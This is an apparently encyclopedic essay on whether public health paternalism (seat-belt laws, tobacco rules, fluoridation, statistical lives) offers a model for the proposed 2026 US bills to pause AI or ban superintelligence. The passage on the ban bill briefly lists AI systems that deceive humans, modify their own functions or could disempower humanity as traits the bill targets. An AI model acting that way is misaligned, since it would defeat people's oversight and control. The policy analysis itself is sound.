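# Public health paternalism as a model for restricting AI

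## What is being compared when AI restrictions are likened to public health laws?

Public health paternalism is the practice of restricting people's choices, without their consent, to protect their own health or safety. Laws that make drivers wear seat belts are the standard example. Governments usually do this through population-level measures, which apply to everyone in a jurisdiction regardless of what each person would have chosen. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and a few members of the US Congress have proposed restrictions on artificial intelligence (AI) that would also apply to everyone but would go much further than a seat-belt law. They would halt the building of the most capable systems or permanently ban some of them. Some writers on AI policy look to public health for precedents, but whether a precedent fits depends on what kind of restriction it is.

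Three health measures come up most often. One is seat-belt laws, which require people in cars to wear a seat belt and fine those who don't. The belt mainly protects the person wearing it.

Tobacco restrictions include taxes, health warnings, advertising bans, minimum ages for buying cigarettes and bans on smoking indoors. Many of them apply to the companies and shops that sell tobacco, though they mostly protect smokers and people who might start smoking.

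Water fluoridation means adjusting the fluoride level in a public water supply to reduce tooth decay. It doesn't require anyone to do anything, but everyone who drinks the tap water gets the fluoride, and avoiding it takes effort and money.

### What counts as paternalism

Many philosophers start from the account in Gerald Dworkin's 1971 essay *Paternalism*, which defines paternalism, roughly, as interfering with someone's liberty of action for reasons that concern only that person's own good. The essay was a reply to John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher who held that a society may use force on its members to prevent harm to others, but never merely for a person's own benefit. The essay lists paternalistic laws then in force, including motorcycle helmet requirements and compulsory saving for retirement. It separately mentions two restrictions that a legislature might one day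 impose, a requirement to wear seat belts rather than just have them fitted, and a ban on selling cigarettes. Laws requiring people to wear seat belts are now common, but bans on cigarette sales are still rare.

The word "only" in that definition matters because almost any law has several justifications, so purely paternalistic laws are hard to find. Dworkin's example is Rhode Island's helmet law. Legislators may have passed it purely to protect riders, but the state's supreme court upheld it on the ground that an injured rider could become dependent on public support. Dworkin thought this reasoning very dubious. It is often more useful to ask which of a law's reasons could justify it alone than to argue over whether the law is paternalistic.

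Dworkin divided paternalistic measures by whom they restrict. Pure paternalism restricts the same people it protects, as when the law makes car passengers wear seat belts. Impure paternalism restricts somebody else, typically a supplier, to protect that supplier's customers. For example, a ban on manufacturing cigarettes restricts tobacco companies to protect smokers. Dworkin suspected that impure cases need stronger reasons, because the companies lose some of their freedom without benefiting from the restriction.

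Dworkin argued that a cigarette ban is paternalistic, even if it can also be described as stopping a company from making people ill, like a ban on factory pollution. Smokers could avoid the harm if they chose to, while people who breathe polluted air cannot. Cigarettes injure smokers only with their active cooperation, and he called it "mistaken theoretically and hypocritical in practice" to pretend otherwise.

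Soft and hard paternalists disagree about whether to stop someone who understands a risk and wants to take it anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an example from Mill, in which someone is about to walk onto a damaged bridge and bystanders cannot warn them because they share no language. A soft paternalist would stop the walker just long enough to find out whether they know about the damage. If they know and still want to cross, the soft paternalist must let them, while a hard paternalist may, at least sometimes, continue to prevent them. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, states the soft position as the view that paternalism is justifiable only where the person's choice was not substantially voluntary. A minimum age for buying cigarettes is easy to defend on soft grounds. Fining an adult who knows the crash statistics and still chooses not to wear a seat belt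 is hard paternalism if the only reason for the fine is to protect that adult.

Dworkin also described a kind of compulsion that people often mistake for paternalism. Suppose all the workers in a trade would like a forty-hour week, but each does better by working longer while the others stop at forty. A legal limit on hours gives the workers something they already want but cannot get separately, because each needs assurance that the rest will comply. The limit therefore doesn't override anyone's view of their own good.

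### The proposals to pause or ban AI

An AI pause is an enforced temporary or conditional halt to developing AI beyond a stated level of capability or computing power. An AI ban prohibits a class of AI systems with no set end date. The best-known American proposals are two open letters, which have no legal force, and two bills in Congress that have not become law.

In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology executives and researchers signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories did not quickly agree. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) later quoted this demand in its findings. No such pause followed the letter, and the leading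 developers now sell models far more powerful than GPT-4.

The second letter, of October 2025, has no time limit. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The full text is in *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, by the letter's organiser, the Future of Life Institute, which has counted more than 71,000 signatures. Superintelligence broadly means AI that greatly exceeds human abilities across most domains, but definitions vary, and the letter's is demanding. Its preamble, reproduced in the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

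The 2025 letter would prohibit building superintelligence until those who want to build it provide evidence and win support. Health laws usually follow the opposite order. Campaigners for seat-belt laws, for example, had to provide evidence and win support before a legislature would restrict anyone. Drug regulators treat a new medicine in much the same way as the letter treats superintelligence.

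The first of the two bills goes after buildings. On 25 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced a moratorium on AI data centers, the large computing sites where companies train and run their models. The U.S. Senate text covers any site used to develop or operate AI models at scale. It also covers sites with a capacity above 20 megawatts whose equipment is designed for very dense or liquid-cooled computing. All construction and upgrading would stop, with no end date. Work could resume only after Congress had passed further laws that

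- require federal approval of AI products before their release;
- prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the industry's wealth with the public;
- hold new data centers to conditions on electricity bills, climate, local consent, subsidies and union jobs.

One of those laws would also have to explicitly end the moratorium. Meanwhile, the United States would stop exporting AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

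The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), called the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". The bill would pause data center construction, so companies could still train stronger models in the data centers they already had. The bill, S. 4214, went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), on the tracking site Congress Docket, lists no action after that. Over 100 communities had enacted their own data center moratoriums by March 2026, according to Sanders's office. These local moratoriums are law, but they govern where companies may build and don't restrict what they may develop.

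The second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, targets the technology itself. It combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on the most advanced systems below it. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and published its text on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

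The ban's scope is less settled than its title suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar released with their announcement, defined superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It added a separate test for systems capable of planning and executing the disempowerment of humanity. The text that followed, as described in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), narrowed the first test to systems that exceed human performance in most domains or tasks. AI systems on sale in 2026 already match people at many tasks, so a court could have read the earlier wording as a ban on products in daily use. Even the later wording sets a much lower bar than the 2025 letter, which referred to "all humans" and "essentially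 all cognitive tasks".

News reports also differ on how the bill treats what it calls precursor characteristics. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the ban covers systems with these traits, which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan, drawing on the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for.

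The pause has a clearer boundary, since it would apply to systems whose training took 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, Stan reports, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing anything to the public. Individuals who broke the prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

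When the bill's text came out, Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on far milder rules. Some advocates of regulation also had reservations. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach" was needed.

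### Who has drawn the comparison

Sanders and Casar liken the prison terms they propose to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. When they draw on health and safety law, their model is usually inspection and licensing rather than seat belt laws. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, Casar complained that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". The data center bill would have federal reviewers ensure that AI products are "safe and effective", the standard American law applies to medicines.

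The explicit comparison with seat belts and tobacco comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the same month he vetoed a state bill on the most powerful models. The report takes no position on any particular bill and does not propose a pause. It uses seat belts to argue that safety and innovation need not conflict, because a belt does not interfere with what a car is for, and requiring belts neither priced Americans out of cars nor made American carmakers less competitive. It notes that acceptance was slow, with 65% of Americans still against mandatory belt laws in 1984. From the cases of seat belts, pesticides and building codes, it concludes that a technology can thrive under rules that align a company's incentives with public safety, are specific for a reason, and do not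 impair the technology's beneficial use.

An AI pause does not easily meet the last of those conditions. Casar has stressed that the bill would not pause all AI systems, so it would leave many present uses alone. But it would stop developers from building the new systems it covers, whereas a seat belt makes an existing car safer.

Bommasani and colleagues drew a different lesson from tobacco. Cigarette companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but the companies spent years publicly casting doubt on that finding. Bommasani and colleagues proposed disclosure as the remedy, with independent checks on what companies disclose, and said they were not attributing the tobacco companies' motives to AI developers. Citing their report in support of an AI ban therefore goes well beyond what they recommended.

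They also acknowledged that the precedents are limited because computing technologies cross borders. Seat belts, building codes and pesticides stay within borders, and tobacco largely does, since the United States can regulate its own cigarette market despite some smuggling. A country that requires drivers to wear seat belts benefits whatever its neighbours do, but a country that pauses AI alone remains exposed to what others build. Both bills try to address this, the first through its export ban and the second by committing the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

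The other limit concerns choice. People can cut much of their own risk by wearing a belt or not smoking, Bommasani and colleagues point out, but nobody can meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society once the systems are in wide use. (With fluoridation it is the protective measure that people find hard to escape.)

The analogy is weak if an AI disaster would harm people who never used the product, but that weakness helps the case for restriction. By Dworkin's reasoning, a cigarette ban is paternalistic because smokers could avoid the harm, unlike the neighbours protected by a pollution rule. Stopping an AI developer to protect people who could not avoid the harm would likewise be ordinary prevention of harm to others, which even Mill allowed, so the complaint that government is treating adults like children has little force. The complaint still has force when a government restricts AI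 to protect willing users from risks they understand and accept, which would be impure paternalism, like a cigarette ban. The argument from harm to others also depends on evidence that the harm is likely, which is disputed.

Part of the case for a pause looks more like the case for the forty-hour week. The findings in the U.S. Senate text cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as willing to support a pause if other countries and companies paused too, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. A law could assure such developers that their domestic competitors would slow down too, but it could not give them that assurance about developers abroad. Not everyone with a say wants to slow down, either. Roll Call reported that President Trump said in September 2026, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins."

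So an AI pause would be only partly paternalistic. The health measures are still worth studying, because their difficulties had little to do with whether they were called paternalistic. Legislators imposed a rule on everyone to prevent harm to people nobody could identify in advance, and most people subject to the rule would never have been harmed without it. How the public judged these rules may have depended on how light the burden was, how clear the evidence was, whether elected bodies had enacted them, and whether they could be tested and reversed. Which of these features made the health measures acceptable, and does an AI pause have them?

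## When may a government restrict everyone for their own protection?

Philosophers and public health scholars disagree about whether a government may protect adults from risks they have chosen to take. A good test case is a seat belt law that fines any adult who rides in a moving car without fastening the belt already fitted to the seat. Wearing a belt is a small burden and mainly helps the wearer, and no legislature can limit the law to the people who are going to crash.

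### Mill's principle and the unsafe bridge

Under the harm principle in Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), fining a competent adult for not wearing a seat belt is wrong unless the fine prevents harm to somebody else. Otherwise, people may reason with the adult, plead with them or warn them, but not force them. The principle does not cover children, so Mill could have accepted a law requiring parents to buckle their children in.

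Mill's exception for people who don't know the danger, such as the walker at the damaged bridge, applies only when the bridge is certain to be unsafe. If it merely might give way, Mill thought only the walker could judge whether crossing was worth the risk, and a bystander should do no more than warn. Driving without a seat belt is a risk of that sort, because almost every journey ends safely with or without one. Mill's principle therefore supports publicizing crash deaths, but not fining an adult who knows the odds.

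Defenders of such laws usually reply, as Rhode Island's supreme court did about helmets, that careless adults impose costs on others. *A Broader Liberty* (Gostin and Gostin, 2009) quotes a federal court in Massachusetts that made the same argument in 1972, saying that after a crash "society picks the person up off the highway". The same reasoning would apply to seat belts.

Gostin and Gostin support these laws but find that reasoning unsatisfying. Nearly every risky activity costs somebody else something, so if such costs counted as harm to others, the harm principle would protect almost nothing. Restrictions may also fail to save money. Sullum (2007), in *An Epidemic of Meddling*, published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, cites a 1997 analysis which concluded that total medical spending would rise if everyone stopped smoking, because smokers tend to die sooner. On that analysis, a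 government concerned only with its budget would have a reason to encourage smoking.

Soft paternalism offers another way to defend the fine. A police officer cannot tell at the roadside which unbelted drivers are badly informed, so a law that protects them has to bind the well-informed too. *Liberalism and Public Health Ethics*, a defence of liberal principles against critics in the field, takes this idea from the legal scholar John Coggon and tentatively suggests that a liberal can accept it if the effect on well-informed people is proportionate. The defence weakens as more drivers learn that belts save lives.

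### Many lives for a slight burden

Gostin and Gostin prefer to defend hard paternalism openly. They argue that it is a mistake to focus, as the usual debate does, on what each individual wants or can competently decide. A government deals with millions of decisions at once and can roughly predict how many deaths they will cause in total. If it can prevent many of those deaths with a small burden on each person, they argue, the fact that people brought the risk on themselves should not be decisive. They judge any proposal by how serious the harm is, how likely the measure is to work, what the state gives up by acting or not acting, and how heavily the measure burdens individuals and businesses.

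A seat belt law does well on all four. It also illustrates what the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose called the prevention paradox, in which a measure that greatly benefits a population offers little to each member. Gostin and Gostin note that a belt rarely makes any difference to a particular person, yet belt laws save thousands of lives a year. They add that people don't readily support such laws because they personally gain so little from them. They use motorcycle helmets to show what happens without compulsion. More than 4,000 Americans died on motorcycles in 2004, over 85% more than in 1997, and they attribute the rise mainly to states that had repealed or relaxed their helmet laws.

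These are statistical lives, and the total hides some losses. In the collection *Perspectives on Paternalism and Public Health* (Parry, Tahzib and Begon, 2022), the philosophers Jessica Begon and Jonathan Parry point out that in a few crashes a seat belt causes an injury the wearer would otherwise have escaped. They ask whether a seat belt law benefits the population or only part of it. One answer is that nobody knows beforehand which crash they will have, and the belt improves everyone's chances. That should satisfy anyone whose main concern is to survive, but it gives no reason to accept the law to a person who understands the odds and still prefers to ride unbelted.

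Sullum objects that the argument has no natural stopping place. If health is what counts, the same argument would let a government weigh every citizen once a year and tax the excess pounds, or hold compulsory exercises in the town square. Gostin and Gostin can answer that these would be serious burdens, and that they defend only slight ones. But they offer no way to measure a burden, and a legislator may think a rule is trivial when some people would find it hard to bear. This matters a great deal when the size of the burden is disputed, though it hardly matters for seat belts, which take a couple of seconds to fasten.

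### Predictable mistakes

The American philosopher Sarah Conly defends compulsion on other grounds in *Against Autonomy* (2012). She argues that people often fail to get what they want because they keep making the same errors of judgment, such as assuming that accidents happen to somebody else or letting a small nuisance now outweigh a large loss later. A driver who doesn't wear a seat belt usually wants to survive the journey as much as anyone. For Conly, requiring the belt serves the driver's own aims, and is justified if the rule works and does more good than harm.

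The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of interference paternalism about means, as opposed to ends. In *Why Paternalism Is Your Friend*, he compares it to a GPS, which suggests a route to a destination the driver has chosen. But a driver can ignore a GPS, and Conly would sometimes remove that option. Sunstein reviewed Conly's book with some sympathy. According to Mark Wilson's *In Defense of Paternalism* (2013), Sunstein treated autonomy in the review as vital in the abstract but people as terrible at judging risk in practice.

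American behaviour fits this account fairly well. Sullum reports that 15% of drivers and front-seat passengers wore seat belts in 1984 and 80% did two decades later. So large a change would be surprising if most of the other 85% had weighed the danger and preferred to accept it. But Sullum attributes much of the change to growing awareness of what belts do, and only part of it to fines. To the extent that awareness caused the change, people's original mistake came from ignorance, and Mill's remedy of warning them was enough.

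Sullum also asks why, if mistakes justify compulsion, the government should let people choose their own spouses, jobs or religions. These choices matter at least as much as wearing a seat belt, and people often get them wrong. The best reply is that officials don't know what a stranger wants from a marriage, but they do know that nearly everyone in a car wants to survive the trip. Conly's argument is therefore weaker the more people's aims differ. Smoking falls between seat belts and marriage, because some smokers would knowingly give up a few years of life for the pleasure.

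Many philosophers think paternalism is wrong mainly because it insults adults by treating them as though they could not run their own lives. Conly replies that everyone, including legislators, makes the errors that paternalistic laws guard against, so these laws don't rank anyone below anyone else. Begon and Parry raise a problem that this reply doesn't solve, which is that people can share a law's goal and still object to its means. For example, a smoker who wants to quit might welcome help with switching to vaping but object to a higher cigarette tax.

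### Is "paternalistic" the right complaint?

James Wilson, a philosopher at University College London, thinks that asking whether a health policy is paternalistic is unproductive. Since most laws have several justifications, Wilson would apply the word only to a particular justification, not to the law itself. The usual complaints about paternalism also apply to other policies. A doctor who overrides a patient could have asked for consent, but a government interferes without individual consent whenever it sets a speed limit or collects a tax. Wilson would ask instead whether the loss of liberty is justified, whatever the motive.

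This argument is most persuasive for measures that can't be tailored to individuals, such as adding fluoride to a shared water supply. It is less clear-cut for seat belt laws, because a state could in principle exempt any adult who passed a test on crash risks and signed a waiver, though checking waivers at the roadside would be inconvenient. If an exemption is practical, a government needs a further reason to refuse it.

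Wilson also wants to change what people treat as normal. In an essay for Parry and colleagues, Wilson describes a "Neglectful State", one that fails to take cost-effective and proportionate steps to make life safer, and argues that such a state wrongs its citizens. Elsewhere Wilson has argued that people have a right to such protection, and that a morally required measure cannot be wrongfully paternalistic. Michael Da Silva, a legal scholar writing in the same collection, imagines someone being forced to eat during a religious fast. The person fasting has a right to food, but that right does not excuse the force. Da Silva concludes that calling health a right only restates how much weight one already gives it against liberty. This seems correct, but it does not refute Wilson's point about the Neglectful State, since Da Silva too wants people to weigh the competing interests openly.

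Even if the label doesn't matter, people may reasonably resent a rule made for their own good. The ethicist Angus Dawson, in the same collection, suggests that the proper objection is often that the rule lacks legitimacy. In a democracy, policy ought to have public support and respect legal protections, and a health agency that ignores both does wrong whatever its motives. Scott Burris, a health law scholar, repeats a sharper version of this point from his colleague Wendy Parmet, that "the nanny is us" in a democracy.

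That slogan leaves out the people who were outvoted. Begon and Parry find it implausible that a dissenting minority has consented to a measure because the majority wanted it. A vote can give a seat belt law authority over people who oppose it, but the law still binds them without their consent.

### Expanding choice, and the trouble with "epidemics"

The public health scholar David Buchanan thinks it is largely a mistake to search for conditions that would justify overriding people's choices. His *Autonomy, paternalism, and justice* (2008) argues that public health should improve health by expanding people's autonomy, and should focus on working out what justice requires. *How Can We (and Why Should We) Analyze the Ethics* (2018), a briefing from the Canadian public health centre NCCHPP, gives examples of what this could involve, such as reducing poverty and widening access to good education.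 People with better options can then change their habits by choice.

For diet or smoking this is a serious alternative. It offers less for seat belts, because belts are already in cars and free to use, which leaves few options to add. Gostin and Gostin also draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that autonomy requires an adequate range of options, not every option. A driver who must wear a belt still has plenty of choices, but a spinal injury would remove many of them. NCCHPP adds that voluntary programmes can be unfair, because better-off people are more likely to act on health information. Such programmes can therefore widen the health gap between rich and poor even as they improve health overall.

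Compulsion can also be unfair. The philosopher Jessica Flanigan, another contributor to Parry and colleagues' collection, argues that fines and taxes hurt people with little money most, and that police enforce prohibitions unevenly. A seat belt law that applies to everyone may still lead to more stops in some neighbourhoods than in others. Flanigan would limit public health officials to addressing contagious disease and environmental harms that people cannot avoid.

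Sullum would draw the line in much the same place, and thinks the language of public health has blurred it. American politicians and officials have spoken of epidemics of obesity, gambling and violent entertainment. Infection happens to people against their will, unlike gambling or leaving a seat belt unfastened. Sullum argues that using the word "epidemic" for infections and risky behavior alike "equates choices with diseases" and makes moral disapproval look like science. It also hides the fact that people choose risky activities because they get something out of them.

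Gostin and Gostin reply that the line between chosen and imposed risk is much less clear. Advertising, addiction, price and friends' habits all shape what people choose, and most people who take risks have others depending on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Health Ethics* adds that health measures usually conflict more with the interests of companies, such as tobacco firms, than with anyone's civil rights. These replies show that many risks are partly chosen and partly imposed, but not that the difference is unimportant. Defenders of compulsion need the distinction too, because it explains why almost everyone accepts quarantine for a deadly infection while many still argue about helmets. An adult who leaves a working seat belt unfastened takes that risk about as freely as anyone can.

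### The intervention ladder

Some writers have tried to give officials a practical guide that doesn't depend on settling these disputes. The best known is the intervention ladder in *Public health: ethical issues* (2007), a report by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body. The ladder ranks measures by how far they intrude on choice, and more intrusive measures need stronger justification. The table lists the rungs from least to most intrusive and adds an equivalent measure for seat belts at each one.

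| Rung | Nuffield's example | Seat belt equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, or monitor | Watching the current situation | Recording crash deaths |
| Provide information | Campaigns to walk more | Advertisements about belts |
| Enable choice | Cycle lanes, help to stop smoking | Fitting belts in every car |
| Change the default | A healthy side dish unless the diner asks for chips | Belts that fasten themselves unless released |
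| Offer incentives | Tax breaks on bicycles for commuting | Cheaper insurance for belt wearers |
| Use disincentives | Cigarette taxes, city parking limits | A surcharge for riding unbelted |
| Restrict choice | Removing unhealthy ingredients from food | Banning the sale of cars without belts |
| Eliminate choice | Compulsory isolation of infectious patients | A car that won't start until everyone is belted |

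Officials have adopted the ladder, and Hampshire County Council's *Archived decisions*, for instance, include it as an appendix. But the ladder ranks measures by their form, which is only a rough guide to how much they burden people. An ordinary seat belt law, for example, is hard to place. It leaves no lawful alternative, which puts it on the top rung with quarantine, but a modest fine for breaking it works much like a cigarette tax. A heavy tax may also burden a poor smoker far more than a seat belt burdens any driver, even though the tax is on a lower rung.

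*A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) criticises the ladder for counting every step up as a loss of autonomy, as if people were freest when the state did nothing. It proposes a two-sided ladder, on which a measure can also count as a gain. Requiring manufacturers to fit seat belts, for example, restricts the companies but gives drivers a choice they didn't have. *Snakes and ladders* goes further, arguing that the original ladder is likely to lead to poor decisions and that it conflicts with the Nuffield report's own values.

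Coggon has identified a problem with judging measures one at a time. Britain's tobacco policy includes many measures, such as plain packets and hidden shop displays. Each leaves people free to smoke, but together they are meant to end smoking. Coggon asks why a government that could not justify banning cigarettes overnight may do the same thing over thirty years. A government that introduces a series of mild restrictions must therefore justify their eventual goal as well as each restriction.

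### The usual conditions for overriding liberty

A checklist by Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Ethics*, asks for more than a place on a scale. It sets health benefits beside other values, including liberty, privacy and justice, without ranking them. As *An overview of ethical frameworks in public health* explains, health goals may override the other values only under five conditions:

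- Effectiveness requires that the measure really does protect health. A belt law must reduce deaths on real roads, where drivers may ignore it.
- Proportionality requires the health benefits to outweigh the infringement.
- Necessity means that no less troubling alternative would achieve the goal. If advertisements alone had persuaded nearly everyone to wear belts, the law would fail.
- Least infringement calls for the mildest workable version, such as a small fine instead of a jail term.
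- Public justification obliges officials to explain the restriction and defend it openly.

Necessity and least infringement overlap so much that *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics* (2017) considers them logically equivalent. Some of Childress's co-authors thought the word "necessity" was too strong. Both conditions are meant to stop officials from using compulsion merely because its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

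*Teaching seven principles for public health ethics* puts the burden of proving that the conditions hold on those who want the restriction. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, however, argues that a policy of doing nothing also rests on value judgments and needs a justification. One can accept both views. A government owes its citizens a reason for leaving a known danger alone, and both a reason and evidence for threatening them with penalties.

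Four conditions from this debate bear on an AI pause. They mix moral requirements with features that may only help a measure win support.

- Low burden is a moral requirement, but the kind of harm decides how low. If the only ground is people's own good, even the defenders of hard paternalism ask for a slight burden, and Mill would allow none. To protect others, a government may impose something as heavy as quarantine, provided it is proportionate. A burden that people barely notice also makes a measure easier to pass.

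- Clear evidence is partly a moral requirement. Officials need good reason to think that the danger is real and the measure will work. They don't need proof, since, as *Liberalism and Public Health Ethics* observes, liberal governments have regulated on best guesses about risk for centuries. Evidence simple enough to persuade most voters is a political advantage.

- Democratic enactment is a moral requirement for a rule that binds people who never agreed to it. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public health* asks governments to minimise measures that have neither individual consent nor an adequate mandate from fair procedures. A vote cannot rescue a measure that is useless or excessive. Popularity beyond what it takes to pass the law helps the law last.

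- The possibility of testing and reversal is not on Childress and colleagues' list, but a duty to review follows from it, because a law that stops working no longer meets the conditions that justified it. Gostin (2008), in *Public Health*, likewise expects policymakers to acknowledge openly when new evidence calls for a rethink. Trying a measure in one place first is desirable, and Childress and colleagues were content for American states to experiment with different approaches that were each morally acceptable. It cannot be a strict requirement, since in an emergency there may be no time for a trial.

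## How should lives that are saved only as statistics be counted?

A seat belt law saves thousands of lives, but hardly anyone can say whose. Officials can estimate the number by comparing a year's death toll with the toll they would have expected without the law. A government that paused AI would be acting for people who are even harder to identify, since supporters of a pause want to prevent a disaster that has never happened and may never happen.

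### Named and unnamed victims

In a 1968 essay, "The Life You Save May Be Your Own", the American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished identified lives, which belong to particular known people in danger, from statistical lives. A statistical life is saved when a measure reduces the expected number of deaths by one among people whom nobody can name beforehand, or usually afterwards. Schelling imagined a six-year-old girl who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas. He thought a great many strangers would send money for her, but that few would give any if they read that without a sales tax Massachusetts hospitals would decline and slightly more patients would die.

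Experiments have partly confirmed this. In 2003 the psychologists Deborah Small and George Loewenstein found that people gave more when the experimenters had already picked the recipient than when they would pick one later. The donors knew they would never learn anything else about the recipient. It isn't clear why this happens, and some of the effect may come from thinking about a single victim instead of a group. The effect is also hard to correct, and when researchers told donors about it, total giving fell.

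People also seem more willing to accept harm to someone unidentified. A government may approve a huge construction project even though somebody will almost certainly die building it, but it would be very unlikely to approve one that required the death of a particular, named worker.

The philosopher Norman Daniels thinks the preference for saving identified people is not only a bias. *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks* (Kelleher, 2013) discusses his example of six patients and five tablets. Alice will die unless she gets all five tablets. Each of the other patients has a one-in-five chance of dying, which a single tablet would remove. Either choice saves one life on average, but Daniels would treat Alice because the risk is concentrated on her. He expects more people to agree if the alternative is to remove a 0.1% risk from each of 1,000 others.

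One objection is that people want to live, and a good chance of living is worth little to someone who dies anyway. Another is that a concern for how risk is spread doesn't always favor the identified person. Suppose five people will die unless a rescuer acts. The rescuer can save Anthony for certain, or save one of the other four without knowing which. Anthony is the identified person, but anyone who wants to spread the chances of survival fairly has a reason to help the other four, who would each get a 25% chance. Daniels's argument supports helping whoever is in the most danger, which is often, but not always, the identified person.

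Being able to identify someone is a poor reason for a public official to favor them. An official who learns the ID numbers of the patients a drug would save has learned nothing about how badly they need it. Whether officials can identify the victims may also depend on accidents such as the price of a genetic test. Relatives and friends may put a person they know first, but a health ministry has no personal tie to the people it serves.

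The medical ethicist Tony Hope devised a case to show what goes wrong when officials consider only how small each person's risk is. A miner is trapped, and the more people join the rescue, the safer each of them is. Each rescuer has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying in a party of 100, but only a 1-in-10,000 chance in a party of 100,000. Every volunteer would prefer the larger party, but it would be expected to lose ten people to save one miner. Hope thought a health system does something similar when it spends more to gain a year of life by rescuing the sick than by preventing illness.

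Kelleher finds the comparison imperfect. Hope's rescuers take on a new risk, while people who go without a preventive drug keep the risk they already had. Many of them could also reduce that risk themselves by eating better or exercising. Kelleher still concludes that a small benefit to each person doesn't make prevention less worthwhile. That seems the right starting point for a government, even one that gives some priority to people in grave danger.

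### What $13 million a life means

If statistical lives count, a government needs a way to decide how much to spend on saving them. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk of death by 1 in 10,000 for each of 10 million people, saving 1,000 lives in expectation. If each person would pay $1,300 for it, together they would pay $13 billion, or $13 million per life saved. Economists call this amount per life the value of a statistical life, and the US Department of Transportation has used figures of roughly this size in recent years. By this test, a measure that saves 1,000 lives is worth having if it costs less than $13 billion.

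The figure is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their own risk of death, not the price of a person, so its name is unfortunate. It becomes unreliable as the risk grows. Few people who would pay $1,300 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk could find $1.3 million to avoid a 1-in-10 risk, and few would agree to die for $13 million. The figure also depends on income, since richer people can pay more for safety. A government can use one figure for all its citizens to avoid valuing the rich more highly, but the figure would still differ between rich and poor countries.

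### Why a good bargain is hard to sell

Geoffrey Rose explained why tiny reductions in risk can save many people. A large group at low risk often produces more cases of a disease than a small group at high risk. In his example of Down's syndrome, mothers under 30 had a risk of only 0.7 per 1,000 births but accounted for 51% of cases because they had so many of the babies. Mothers of 40 and over, whose individual risk was many times higher, accounted for 13%. A programme aimed only at the mothers at highest risk would therefore miss most cases.

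The same arithmetic produces the prevention paradox. Kelleher imagines a population of 300 million in which everyone has a 2-in-10-million chance of dying from a disease. Halving that risk prevents 30 deaths, but it lowers each person's risk by only 1 in 10 million, which is about the risk an American accepts on an average car trip. Someone willing to take that risk to buy a cupcake may not see the reduction as much of a benefit.

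Seat belts offer each wearer more than that, but the pattern is similar. Travelwest, a transport information service in the west of England, draws on Rose to explain that many hundreds of people must wear belts to prevent one death. This explains the weak public support that Gostin and Gostin noticed. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* adds that measures aimed at people clearly at high risk have more intuitive appeal, because those people seem the most likely to benefit.

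Even a rare harm can cancel out a small benefit to each person. Rose cited a World Health Organization trial of clofibrate, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The drug seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about 1 in 1,000 people a year. Rose therefore wanted campaigners to produce adequate evidence of safety before giving a whole population something new, such as a drug, but was more relaxed about taking away a harmful exposure, such as cigarette smoke.

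The difficulty is moral as well as political. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, describes it as a conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. Cambridge Public Health's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* also treats protecting the vulnerable and doing the most good as separate concerns that can conflict. A large total of lives saved may persuade a health minister, but it doesn't explain why a particular unwilling driver should accept the rule.

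### Justifying a risk to each person

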